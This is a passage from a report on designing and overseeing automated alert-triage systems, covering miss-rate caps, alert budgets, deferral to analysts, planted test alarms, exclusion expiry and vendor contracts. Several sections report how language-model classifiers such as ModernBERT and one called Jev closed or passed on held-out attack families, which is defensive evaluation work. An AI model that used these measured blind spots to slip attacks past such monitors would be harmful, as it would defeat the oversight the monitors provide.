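number of reviews, subject to misses of kind k / real alerts of kind k ≤ α_k for every k

System A misses 2% of common problems and 100% of severe ones, while System B misses 5% of common problems and 20% of severe ones. If misses are capped at 5% for common problems and 20% for severe ones, only B passes. If the five severe alerts belong to a recognisable type of 10,000 alerts, keeping System A and reviewing every alert of that type is even better. This adds about 9,000 reviews but prevents all 50,000 units of severe harm, so the total loss falls to about 19,500, less than half that of B.

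A cap on the miss rate is difficult to support because it requires many examples. Under conformal risk control, even a threshold that closes none of the n known cases guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 1 / (n + 1). The stricter method needs about three times as many cases to support the same cap with 95% confidence.

| Cap on severe misses | Cases needed for the average guarantee | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
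|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 5 | 17 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With five severe cases a year, the organisation would need about 20 years of data to support a 1% cap on average, and 60 years for the stricter version. If a system has too few examples of a kind of case to support its cap, conformal risk control requires it to review every alert of that kind. This is a sensible default for severe cases, and it adds little work when the alerts are few and easy to recognise.

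Syed and Yasaei found the same shortage of data in a hospital. Their cap held overall, but not for alarms without a usable pulse signal, which made up 6% of the total. Among silenced alarms in that group, 16 of 213 (7.5%) were true, compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) where every signal was present. The group was too small to support its own cap, but they point out that never silencing those alarms would have little downside.

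Another way to protect each kind is to minimise the miss rate of whichever kind the system serves worst:

the largest value of (misses of kind k / real alerts of kind k)

A scores 100% and B scores 20% on this measure, and nobody has to choose a cap. However, the measure protects a trivial kind as much as a deadly one. If one kind is nearly impossible to tell from false alarms, the system will spend most of its reviews on that kind, because nothing else can improve the score. The miss rate is also unstable for the rarest kinds, because with two real cases a year it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

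### An alert budget

Many teams can't hire more analysts, whatever the best threshold would be. Their objective should start from M, the number of alerts they can review, and maximise

real alerts among the M ranked highest / all real alerts

PhysioNet's 2025 contest, described in *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025), used this measure. It asked entrants to write software that looks for signs of Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, in recordings of patients' heartbeats. A blood test can confirm the disease, but many affected areas have far too few tests, so the score was the share of infected patients whom the software ranked in the top 5% of all patients.

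About 2% of the patients were infected, so a perfect ranking would have found them all and a random one would have found 5%. The best entry found an average of 32% across three hidden datasets, with results ranging from 12.5% to 47%. The median entry scored 0.279 on the data used during the contest and 0.100 on one of the hidden datasets. A team that plans its staffing around a vendor's test result should expect a similar drop when the system runs on the team's own data.

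An alert budget suits a team with fixed hours, and Ndichu and colleagues likewise recommend judging a ranking by the number of alerts analysts can handle in a day. But an alert budget still counts every real alert equally. System A finds 97% of the real alerts in about 10,440 reviews but prevents only 9% of the 55,000 units of harm at stake. System B prevents 81% of the harm, though it needs three times as many reviews.

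The remedy is to rank alerts by expected harm, the sum of p_k × C_k used earlier. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a severe problem has an expected harm of 10 units, so it ranks above a 50% chance of a common one, which has an expected harm of 5. The ranking also shows whether the team is large enough. If the last alert that analysts reach has an expected harm of 20 units, one more review would cost one unit and prevent about 20 units of harm. U.S. Bank's managers got this kind of information from sampling below the bank's alert caps, until the bank stopped the sampling.

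A budget can also protect unfamiliar incidents better than a cap does. If a model recognises known attacks easily, it can meet a cap with very few reviews and close everything else, including attacks it doesn't recognise. In the tests by Kisielewicz and colleagues, ModernBERT's conformal rule sent on or flagged less than 1% of harmless traffic and closed 65% of the worst held-out family. A budget of 5% of harmless traffic reduced the share closed to about 44%. An organisation with spare analysts should use them even when its system already meets the cap.

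### Extra weight for rare or unfamiliar alerts

A developer can also favour rare alerts directly. One common method is to weight each kind in training by the inverse of its frequency, which makes the objective

the average over kinds of (misses of kind k / real alerts of kind k)

System A scores 51% and B 12.5%, so this objective prefers B. In the example queue, it counts a severe miss 100 times as heavily as a common one because common problems are 100 times as frequent, but the true cost ratio is 1,000. It also prefers B partly by luck, since it would give the same extra weight to an equally rare kind of alert about printer paper. An organisation that knows which kinds of alert are severe should weight misses by their costs instead of by frequency.

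Weighting by frequency needs past examples, which a new kind of incident doesn't have. For those, the system can measure how far each alert is from anything in its training data and rank alerts by

expected harm + w × unfamiliarity

where w sets how much unfamiliarity counts. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried a related method, in which ModernBERT used part of its 5% budget on requests unlike any it had trained on. In one training run, the share of the worst held-out family that it passed on rose from 81% to 87%. For the other families it changed by no more than four percentage points.

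This is a modest gain, and most unusual alerts are harmless. In tests by Uetz and colleagues, ranking by rarity alone did slightly worse than guessing. A large w could therefore fill the queue with alerts about new printers and new employees. It seems better to reserve a fixed share of reviews, perhaps 5%, for unfamiliar alerts, because the organisation then knows exactly how many reviews the protection uses and can see what they find.

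### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Some systems can act on an alert automatically, for example by blocking an account, as well as close it or send it for review. Suppose that wrongly acting on a false alarm costs F units. For an alert that could only be one kind of problem, the expected costs are

- p × C for closing the alert,
- (1 − p) × F for acting on it automatically,
- 1 for passing it to a person.

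The system should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. If F is 50, a possible severe problem should go to a person whenever its probability is between 0.01% and 98%. The range for human review is therefore very wide for severe alerts, and has little to do with whether the model's estimate is close to 50%.

Chowdhury and Tanvir's safety rule escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, a range they define as highly uncertain, even if the alert falls below the cost-based threshold. But that threshold is 9.1%, so the system already escalates every such alert and the rule never changes a decision. A useful rule for alerts that point to something severe would cover probabilities far below 45%.

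The calculation also assumes that analysts are always right. If they recognise only 70% of real severe alerts, passing an alert to them costs 1 + 0.3 × p × 10,000 on average, and automatic action has a lower average cost when p is above about 1.6%. When a mistaken action is easy to reverse, the system can act at once and have an analyst check it afterwards.

Deferral works only if the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. ModernBERT gave between 37% and 60% of the worst held-out family a probability below 5%, depending on the training run, so a rule that deferred doubtful cases would have missed them. Kisielewicz and colleagues tried asking a model the same question in several ways and escalating when the answers differed. With the same budget, this caught fewer held-out attacks than the model's ordinary score. Syed and Yasaei trained a separate score for the quality of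 the heart signals and let the system silence an alarm only when the quality was high. The score responded to poor signals, but using it never improved the balance between false alarms silenced and true alarms kept.

Somebody also has to read each deferred alert. Syed and Yasaei's third category marks alarms for review, but their study was retrospective and had no nurse to do the review. In a real ward, an uncertain heart alarm would have to sound as usual, because there is no time to queue it for a specialist. In a SOC, leaving a deferred alert unread for three weeks has almost the same effect as closing it.

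If several systems handle an alert in turn, a person sees only the alerts that every earlier stage lets through. When Kisielewicz and colleagues put fixed rules in front of Jev to save money, the combination passed on at least 89% of every held-out family. But it passed on only 73% of a collection of attacks from 2025 and 2026, compared with 98% for Jev alone.

### When the cost of a severe miss is a guess

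Equating a severe miss with 10,000 reviews is only a rough estimate, but that is enough for many decisions. System B is better than A whenever preventing a severe miss is worth more than about 5,000 reviews, whether the true figure is 6,000 or 6 million. At ten minutes each, 5,000 reviews take about 830 hours, or roughly half a year of one analyst's work. A manager can probably say whether preventing one such incident would be worth that much work, even if they couldn't put a price on it.

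Managers who don't estimate the harm of a severe miss still assume a figure when they choose a system or a penalty. Picking System A for its lower miss rate implies that a severe miss does less than 5,000 units of harm, and picking a flat penalty implies that it does the same harm as a common one. Writing the figure down at least lets colleagues challenge it. If a tenfold change in the estimate would reverse the decision, the organisation should choose the more cautious system or set a separate cap on severe misses.

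### When the cost is so high that nothing seems safe to close

Even with a cost of 10,000, the average alert in the example queue isn't worth reviewing, because its expected harm is only 0.55 units, which is less than the cost of a review. A system with any skill can close most of the queue and concentrate on the alerts with much higher chances of harm.

If missing a rare warning did a million units of harm, the average expected harm per alert would be about 50 units. If that figure is right, the organisation should review nearly everything, since 100,000 units of review would prevent about 5 million units of harm. If it can't review that many alerts, it can still rank them by expected harm and review as many as possible. It should then reserve some hours for common problems, which would otherwise get no attention.

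The objection is stronger on the question of evidence. It takes about 30,000 harmless reviews in a row to support closing a type of alert at a threshold of 1 in 10,000, and few types will ever have that many. A low score from a model is therefore a weak reason to close a severe type of alert. A specific explanation is much better, such as confirmation that the security team commissioned the scan that triggered the alert, or that the alert repeats one an analyst already has open.

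### Kinds of incident that nobody has named

Caps and costs for each kind of warning can't protect a kind that is missing from the list. An organisation can reduce this gap by defining kinds by their possible consequences as well as their causes. For example, a category for any product that might injure someone would have covered the overheating charger. This won't help when a warning's text doesn't show how serious it is.

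The organisation can also estimate how often new kinds of real alert will appear. The Good–Turing method, which *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) builds into a conformal test for new labels, estimates this from the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If ten of last year's 505 real alerts were the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next real alert is of a new kind is about 10/505, or 2%. The organisation could expect about ten such alerts a year. The true number may be higher, because real alerts that the system closed are missing from the records.

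That estimate can justify reserving some reviews for unfamiliar alerts, but it can't identify those alerts in advance. The best protection for these incidents combines three measures outside the caps: sending unrecognised alerts to a person by default, reviewing a random sample of closed alerts, and testing regularly with held-out alert types.

### Matching the objective to the circumstances

Most organisations will need more than one of these objectives, because a single queue usually contains several of the situations below.

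| Circumstances | Suitable objective | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation can estimate costs to within a factor of ten and has checked the model's probabilities | Lowest total cost, weighted by severity | Poor estimates of very small probabilities |
| All real alerts are about equally serious, and there are hundreds of known cases | Fewest reviews under an overall cap | A serious minority that the average hides |
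| Some kinds are much more serious, and each has dozens or hundreds of known cases | Fewest reviews under a separate cap for each kind | Caps tighter than the number of cases can support |
| A serious kind is easy to recognise but has only a few known cases | Review of every alert of that kind | A sudden rise in volume |
| The number of analysts is fixed | Most expected harm found within the alert budget | High expected harm just below the cut-off |
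| New kinds of incident are likely | Any of the above, with some reviews reserved for unfamiliar alerts | New incidents that look familiar and harmless |
| The system can act by itself, but a wrong action does harm | Lowest expected cost of closing, acting or passing to a person | Confident mistakes, and deferred alerts that nobody reads |

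## Keeping the objective in force after deployment

A triage system trained with sensible penalties for errors can still miss severe alerts, because people keep making decisions about it after launch. A manager whose bonus depends on short queues can raise the closing threshold, add exclusions or cancel the review of closed alerts. A vendor paid for each closure has a similar incentive to close more. Over time, the bonus plan or the contract can influence which alerts are closed more than the penalties used in training.

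### Why paying for closures draws effort from misses

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. In their model, people on a fixed wage will work a certain number of hours and don't mind how they divide them, so they follow instructions. Once the employer pays a bonus for a measured task, they earn less for every hour they spend on anything else.

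Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours a week looking after a triage system. Each hour spent tuning it to close more false alarms saves 10 units of review work. Each hour spent looking for missed warnings prevents 30 units of harm for the first ten hours each week, after which there are none left to find. The organisation can measure the review work saved but not the harm prevented.

| Pay | Hours tuning | Hours looking for misses | Review saved | Harm prevented | Total value |
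|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 30 | 10 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Bonus for review saved | 45 | 0 | 450 | 0 | 450 |

Because of the bonus, the engineer works five extra hours and the measured figure rises by 50%, but the total value falls by a quarter.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage works better than any bonus when a job is worthless unless its unmeasured task is also done. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although commercial building contracts often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a bonus for speed is less dangerous. By the same reasoning, an organisation that can't measure missed warnings shouldn't pay anyone for closing alerts.

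The model assumes that people do decent work without a bonus, which isn't true of everyone. The supporting evidence also comes from other fields, such as electronics, where firms tended to employ their own sales staff instead of using outside agents when individual sales were hard to measure. But the model suggests that an organisation can improve triage by finding ways to measure misses and by giving the search for them to someone who gets no bonus for closing alerts.

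### Planting test alarms

The most direct way to measure misses is to plant alarms that should reach a person and count how many do. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection, though the best evidence now comes from airports.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how threat image projection works at one airport. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to about 3% of the bags on screen. When the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the software immediately shows whether it added the item. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

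Over four years, 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million planted images. The airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their baggage. Screeners who found more planted images did better in these tests, so detection rates for planted images help identify the better screeners. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images, so the planted-image rates overstate how well they detect real items.

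It is less clear whether planting makes people better at finding real threats. It did in Becker and colleagues' laboratory experiment, provided the planted targets resembled the real ones. At the airport, screeners found a growing share of planted images over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had begun to recognise images they had seen before. There was also no comparison group, because every screener saw planted images.

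Screeners sometimes recognise a planted image because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 such images. In about one image in six, the item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. They estimate that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate on planted images would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Easy bags inflated detection much more, and leaving out the least cluttered ones lowered it by about 10 percentage points. An organisation planting security alarms should therefore worry most about making them too easy, for example by always using well-known malware on a quiet server.

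A trained model can also learn clues unrelated to danger. Canale trained a program to recognise malicious files. It wrongly flagged 0.09% of harmless files built with software tools that appeared in its training data, but 29.9% of those built with other tools. The program had partly learned to recognise the tools. A triage model trained on planted alarms might likewise learn to recognise the software that generates them.

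Alarms planted as tests should stay out of the training data, along with analysts' verdicts on them. In a system like AACT, they should also stay out of the running investigation rates. Otherwise, an analyst who investigates a planted alarm makes the system more likely to forward the next one. The tester can also check whether a simple classifier picks out the planted alarms from usernames, times and formatting alone. Canale ran a similar check on the simulated attacks and found that identifiers predicted them no better than random guessing.

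### What 59 planted alarms can prove

Suppose an organisation plants 59 varied alarms of one rare kind and all of them reach an analyst. If the system's true miss rate for that kind were 5%, the chance of this result would be

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

A higher miss rate would make the result even less likely. The organisation can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. Ten successes out of ten would show only that it is below about 26%.

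The result applies only to the kinds of alarm that were planted, and it is too optimistic if real incidents are harder to spot. Planting fifty-nine copies of the same alarm tests little more than planting one. A system that sends everything to analysts would pass, so the test means little unless the organisation also checks their workload.

Testing 20 kinds would add only 1,180 reviews a year, or about 1% of the example queue. The analyst should learn that an alarm was planted as soon as they decide what to do with it, before anyone blocks an account or wakes a colleague.

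### Re-testing after each retraining

Testing a system on held-out incident types helps show how it handles incidents nobody planned for. Canale's detection rules did far worse on attack types that weren't used to tune them. Tests on familiar attacks would not have revealed this weakness.

Before a retrained model goes live, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same held-out alerts. A sensible default is to block the release if the new version closes more of the severe alerts. A vendor's switch to a different language model counts as retraining, even if the organisation's settings stay the same.

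Held-out types become less useful for testing over time, because a developer who keeps adjusting the system after seeing the results gradually tunes it to them. The organisation can move a few types into training each year and replace them with new ones. Recorded attacks are a good source of replacements. Tsegai and colleagues used such recordings to build a benchmark in which the triage system starts from one alert and has to search a working log database for evidence, as an analyst would.

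Performance can also change without retraining. On a public collection of malware, Canale set a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files. In two of the following 11 months, it flagged 0.35% and 0.62% of them, although the model still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly. New malware families grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, and the model detected them less reliably than known ones. The tests should therefore run on a schedule, perhaps every quarter, as well as after each update.

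### Giving every exclusion an owner and an expiry date

US federal regulations already require pipeline operators to review silenced alarms. At least once a month, operators must identify any safety-related monitoring points that have had their alarms inhibited, been taken out of monitoring, or produced false alarms (eCFR).

Security software usually leaves such reviews to the customer. Microsoft and Datadog both let users set an expiry date when they suppress an alert, but neither requires one. Microsoft's tool can also show how many past alerts a new rule would have suppressed. In separate guidance, Microsoft recommends giving each rule an owner, recording the reason for it and regularly auditing the suppressed alerts. An organisation should make all of this compulsory. It should also keep a record of who added each exclusion and why, even after the exclusion expires, as *Implementing Intelligent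 Alert Suppression in Google SecOps* suggests.

Six months is a reasonable first limit for an exclusion, since the SigmaHQ maintainers seldom withdrew one after that. An organisation with 300 exclusions would face 600 renewal decisions a year, or 100 hours of work at ten minutes each. It could save time by allowing a year for exclusions that affect only common, minor problems. An exclusion's owner should see a sample of what it filtered out before renewing it, or renewal will become a formality.

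The way an organisation silences an alert also affects which records it keeps. Elastic's *Reduce noise and false positives* warns that an exception permanently prevents its software from creating the alert record. Elastic's suppression feature keeps the first alert in a group, while snoozing stores every alert and pauses only the notifications. An organisation should use exceptions sparingly for anything that could be severe, because it may need those records after an incident.

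A trained model has no list of exclusions, but the organisation can make one each month by listing the categories in which the model closed every alert. The organisation can then give each category an owner and a review date.

### Searching closed alerts after an incident

After confirming an incident, an organisation should search the closed alerts from the preceding months for the same users, machines, addresses and customers. Any closed alert that belonged to the incident counts as a miss, even if another alert later revealed the problem. For each miss, the organisation should record what closed the alert (the model, an exclusion or an analyst) and how much earlier it could have acted.

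Pipeline regulation also offers a precedent. *Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009), a rule from the US pipeline safety regulator, PHMSA, requires operators to review reportable accidents to determine whether control-room actions contributed.

Hindsight makes old alerts look more obvious than they were. At the Illinois centre, the database attacker's five early scans resembled thousands of others, and reviewing every similar scan might not have been worthwhile. Before changing the threshold, the organisation can mix the missed alerts with similar harmless ones and ask an analyst who doesn't know the case which deserve attention. If the analyst can't tell the two groups apart, the missed alerts still count as misses, but a better detector would probably help more than a lower threshold.

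### Reporting misses beside closures

Managers tend to act on the figures in their regular report. If it contains only closures and hours saved, they will see the benefits of closing more alerts every month and the harm only after a disaster. Each closure figure should therefore have a measure of misses next to it:

| Closure figure | Figure to put beside it |
|---|---|
| Alerts closed, by kind | Real alerts found in a random review of closures, and the number reviewed |
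| Average closing time | Planted alarms missed, by kind, and the number planted |
| Analyst hours saved | Closed alerts later linked to an incident |
| Exclusions added | Exclusions withdrawn, and those past their expiry date |

The report should count missed incidents as well as closed alerts. If nobody checked for missed incidents, the entry should read "not measured", because a zero would suggest that someone looked and found none.

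### Who should control the checks

U.S. Bank's managers controlled the sampling that showed what their caps were missing, so they could end it. NASA had a similar weakness. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the shuttle Columbia and its seven crew members, safety staff needed more independence from the shuttle programme. Decades earlier, NASA had set up a reliability office with money from the human spaceflight programme, and the board notes that the office had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963.

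The board recommended an independent engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. It alone would grant exceptions to technical standards, and it would decide what counted as an anomaly. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported.

In the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026, American bank regulators now write that the quality of a model's validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on how the bank organises its risk management. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) calls this a notable shift from the earlier guidance, which dealt in detail with separate reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge developers. The new guidance still asks for reviewers with expertise,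 enough independence to be objective and the standing to get things changed. It is not binding and does not cover generative or agentic AI.

A small organisation may not need a separate department, but someone outside the team that is judged on workload should control the budget for these checks. That person should also be able to reopen a closed category without the team's consent. A checker who isn't responsible for workload may want analysts to review everything, so the role should come with a fixed number of review hours.

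### Contracts that don't reward silence

A buyer can remove much of a vendor's incentive to close real alerts without paying more. Suppose a vendor charges $1 for each alert it closes and closes 90,000 of the 100,000 in the example queue. The buyer could instead offer $0.90 for every alert the vendor handles, whether it closes or escalates it. The bill would still be $90,000, but closing the five severe alerts would no longer earn the vendor an extra $5.

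The flat fee creates a different problem, because the vendor could send all 100,000 alerts to the buyer's analysts and still collect the money. The contract therefore needs a limit on escalations and a test for misses. Each protection has a price:

| Term | Cost to the buyer | Cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| The same fee for closing and escalating | Pays for escalations that its staff must still review | Earns nothing extra by closing more |
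| A limit on escalations | May need to pay more when real incidents increase | Must keep improving the system to stay within it |
| Part of the fee depends on planted alarms | Has to create realistic alarms | May lose money through bad luck |
| Access to all closed alerts for a year | Needs analysts to read a sample | Pays for storage and exposes its mistakes |
| A held-out test before each model change | Waits longer for improvements | Releases updates more slowly |

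The planted-alarm test must be fair to a good vendor. If the vendor has to catch all 59 planted alarms, a system with a true miss rate of 1% will fail about 45% of the time. If the test instead uses 181 alarms and allows up to four misses, the same system will pass about 96% of the time, while a system with a 5% miss rate will still have less than a 5% chance of passing. The extra 122 alarms take the buyer some time to review, but the vendor should accept a lower price because it faces less risk.

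A penalty for missing real incidents may discourage a vendor from reporting misses that only the vendor can see. Severe incidents are also so rare that the penalty might not apply for years. Planted alarms avoid both problems because the buyer knows which alarms it planted and chooses how many to plant.

If a vendor won't reveal how its model works, the buyer can still test its results. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve expects banks to validate and monitor even products whose code or data they can't see. If a buyer can't test for misses at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument is a reason to keep triage of severe alerts in-house, with staff on fixed pay.

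### Signs that the objective is failing

Some warning signs are visible before a serious incident:

- Escalations in one category fall although the organisation's products, detectors and customers haven't changed.
- Customers, police or journalists report incidents before the triage system does.
- The system catches nearly all planted alarms but does much worse in surprise tests.
- Managers postpone the review of closed alerts because the team is busy.
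- Owners renew every exclusion without changing any.
- The vendor or the team widens the definition of "resolved".
- Staff fix problems informally so that they don't have to record them.

Between October 2000 and March 2003, government inspectors at Kennedy Space Center recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called this rate, 0.014%, "statistically improbable". Managers had discouraged inspectors from rejecting contractors' work and told them to help fix it instead, so many defects never entered the records.

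A fall in escalations can have a harmless cause, such as a repair to a noisy detector. Reviewers should first check whether the detector still raises as many alerts as before. If it does, the change happened in triage, and they should read a sample of the newly closed alerts.

For rare kinds of alert, a drop in escalations appears too slowly to be useful. If a category normally produces one escalation a month at random times, the chance of three months without any is about 5%, so a silent quarter deserves investigation. If it normally produces one a year, the chance falls to 5% only after three years. Planted alarms can reveal within days that the triage system is burying these alerts.
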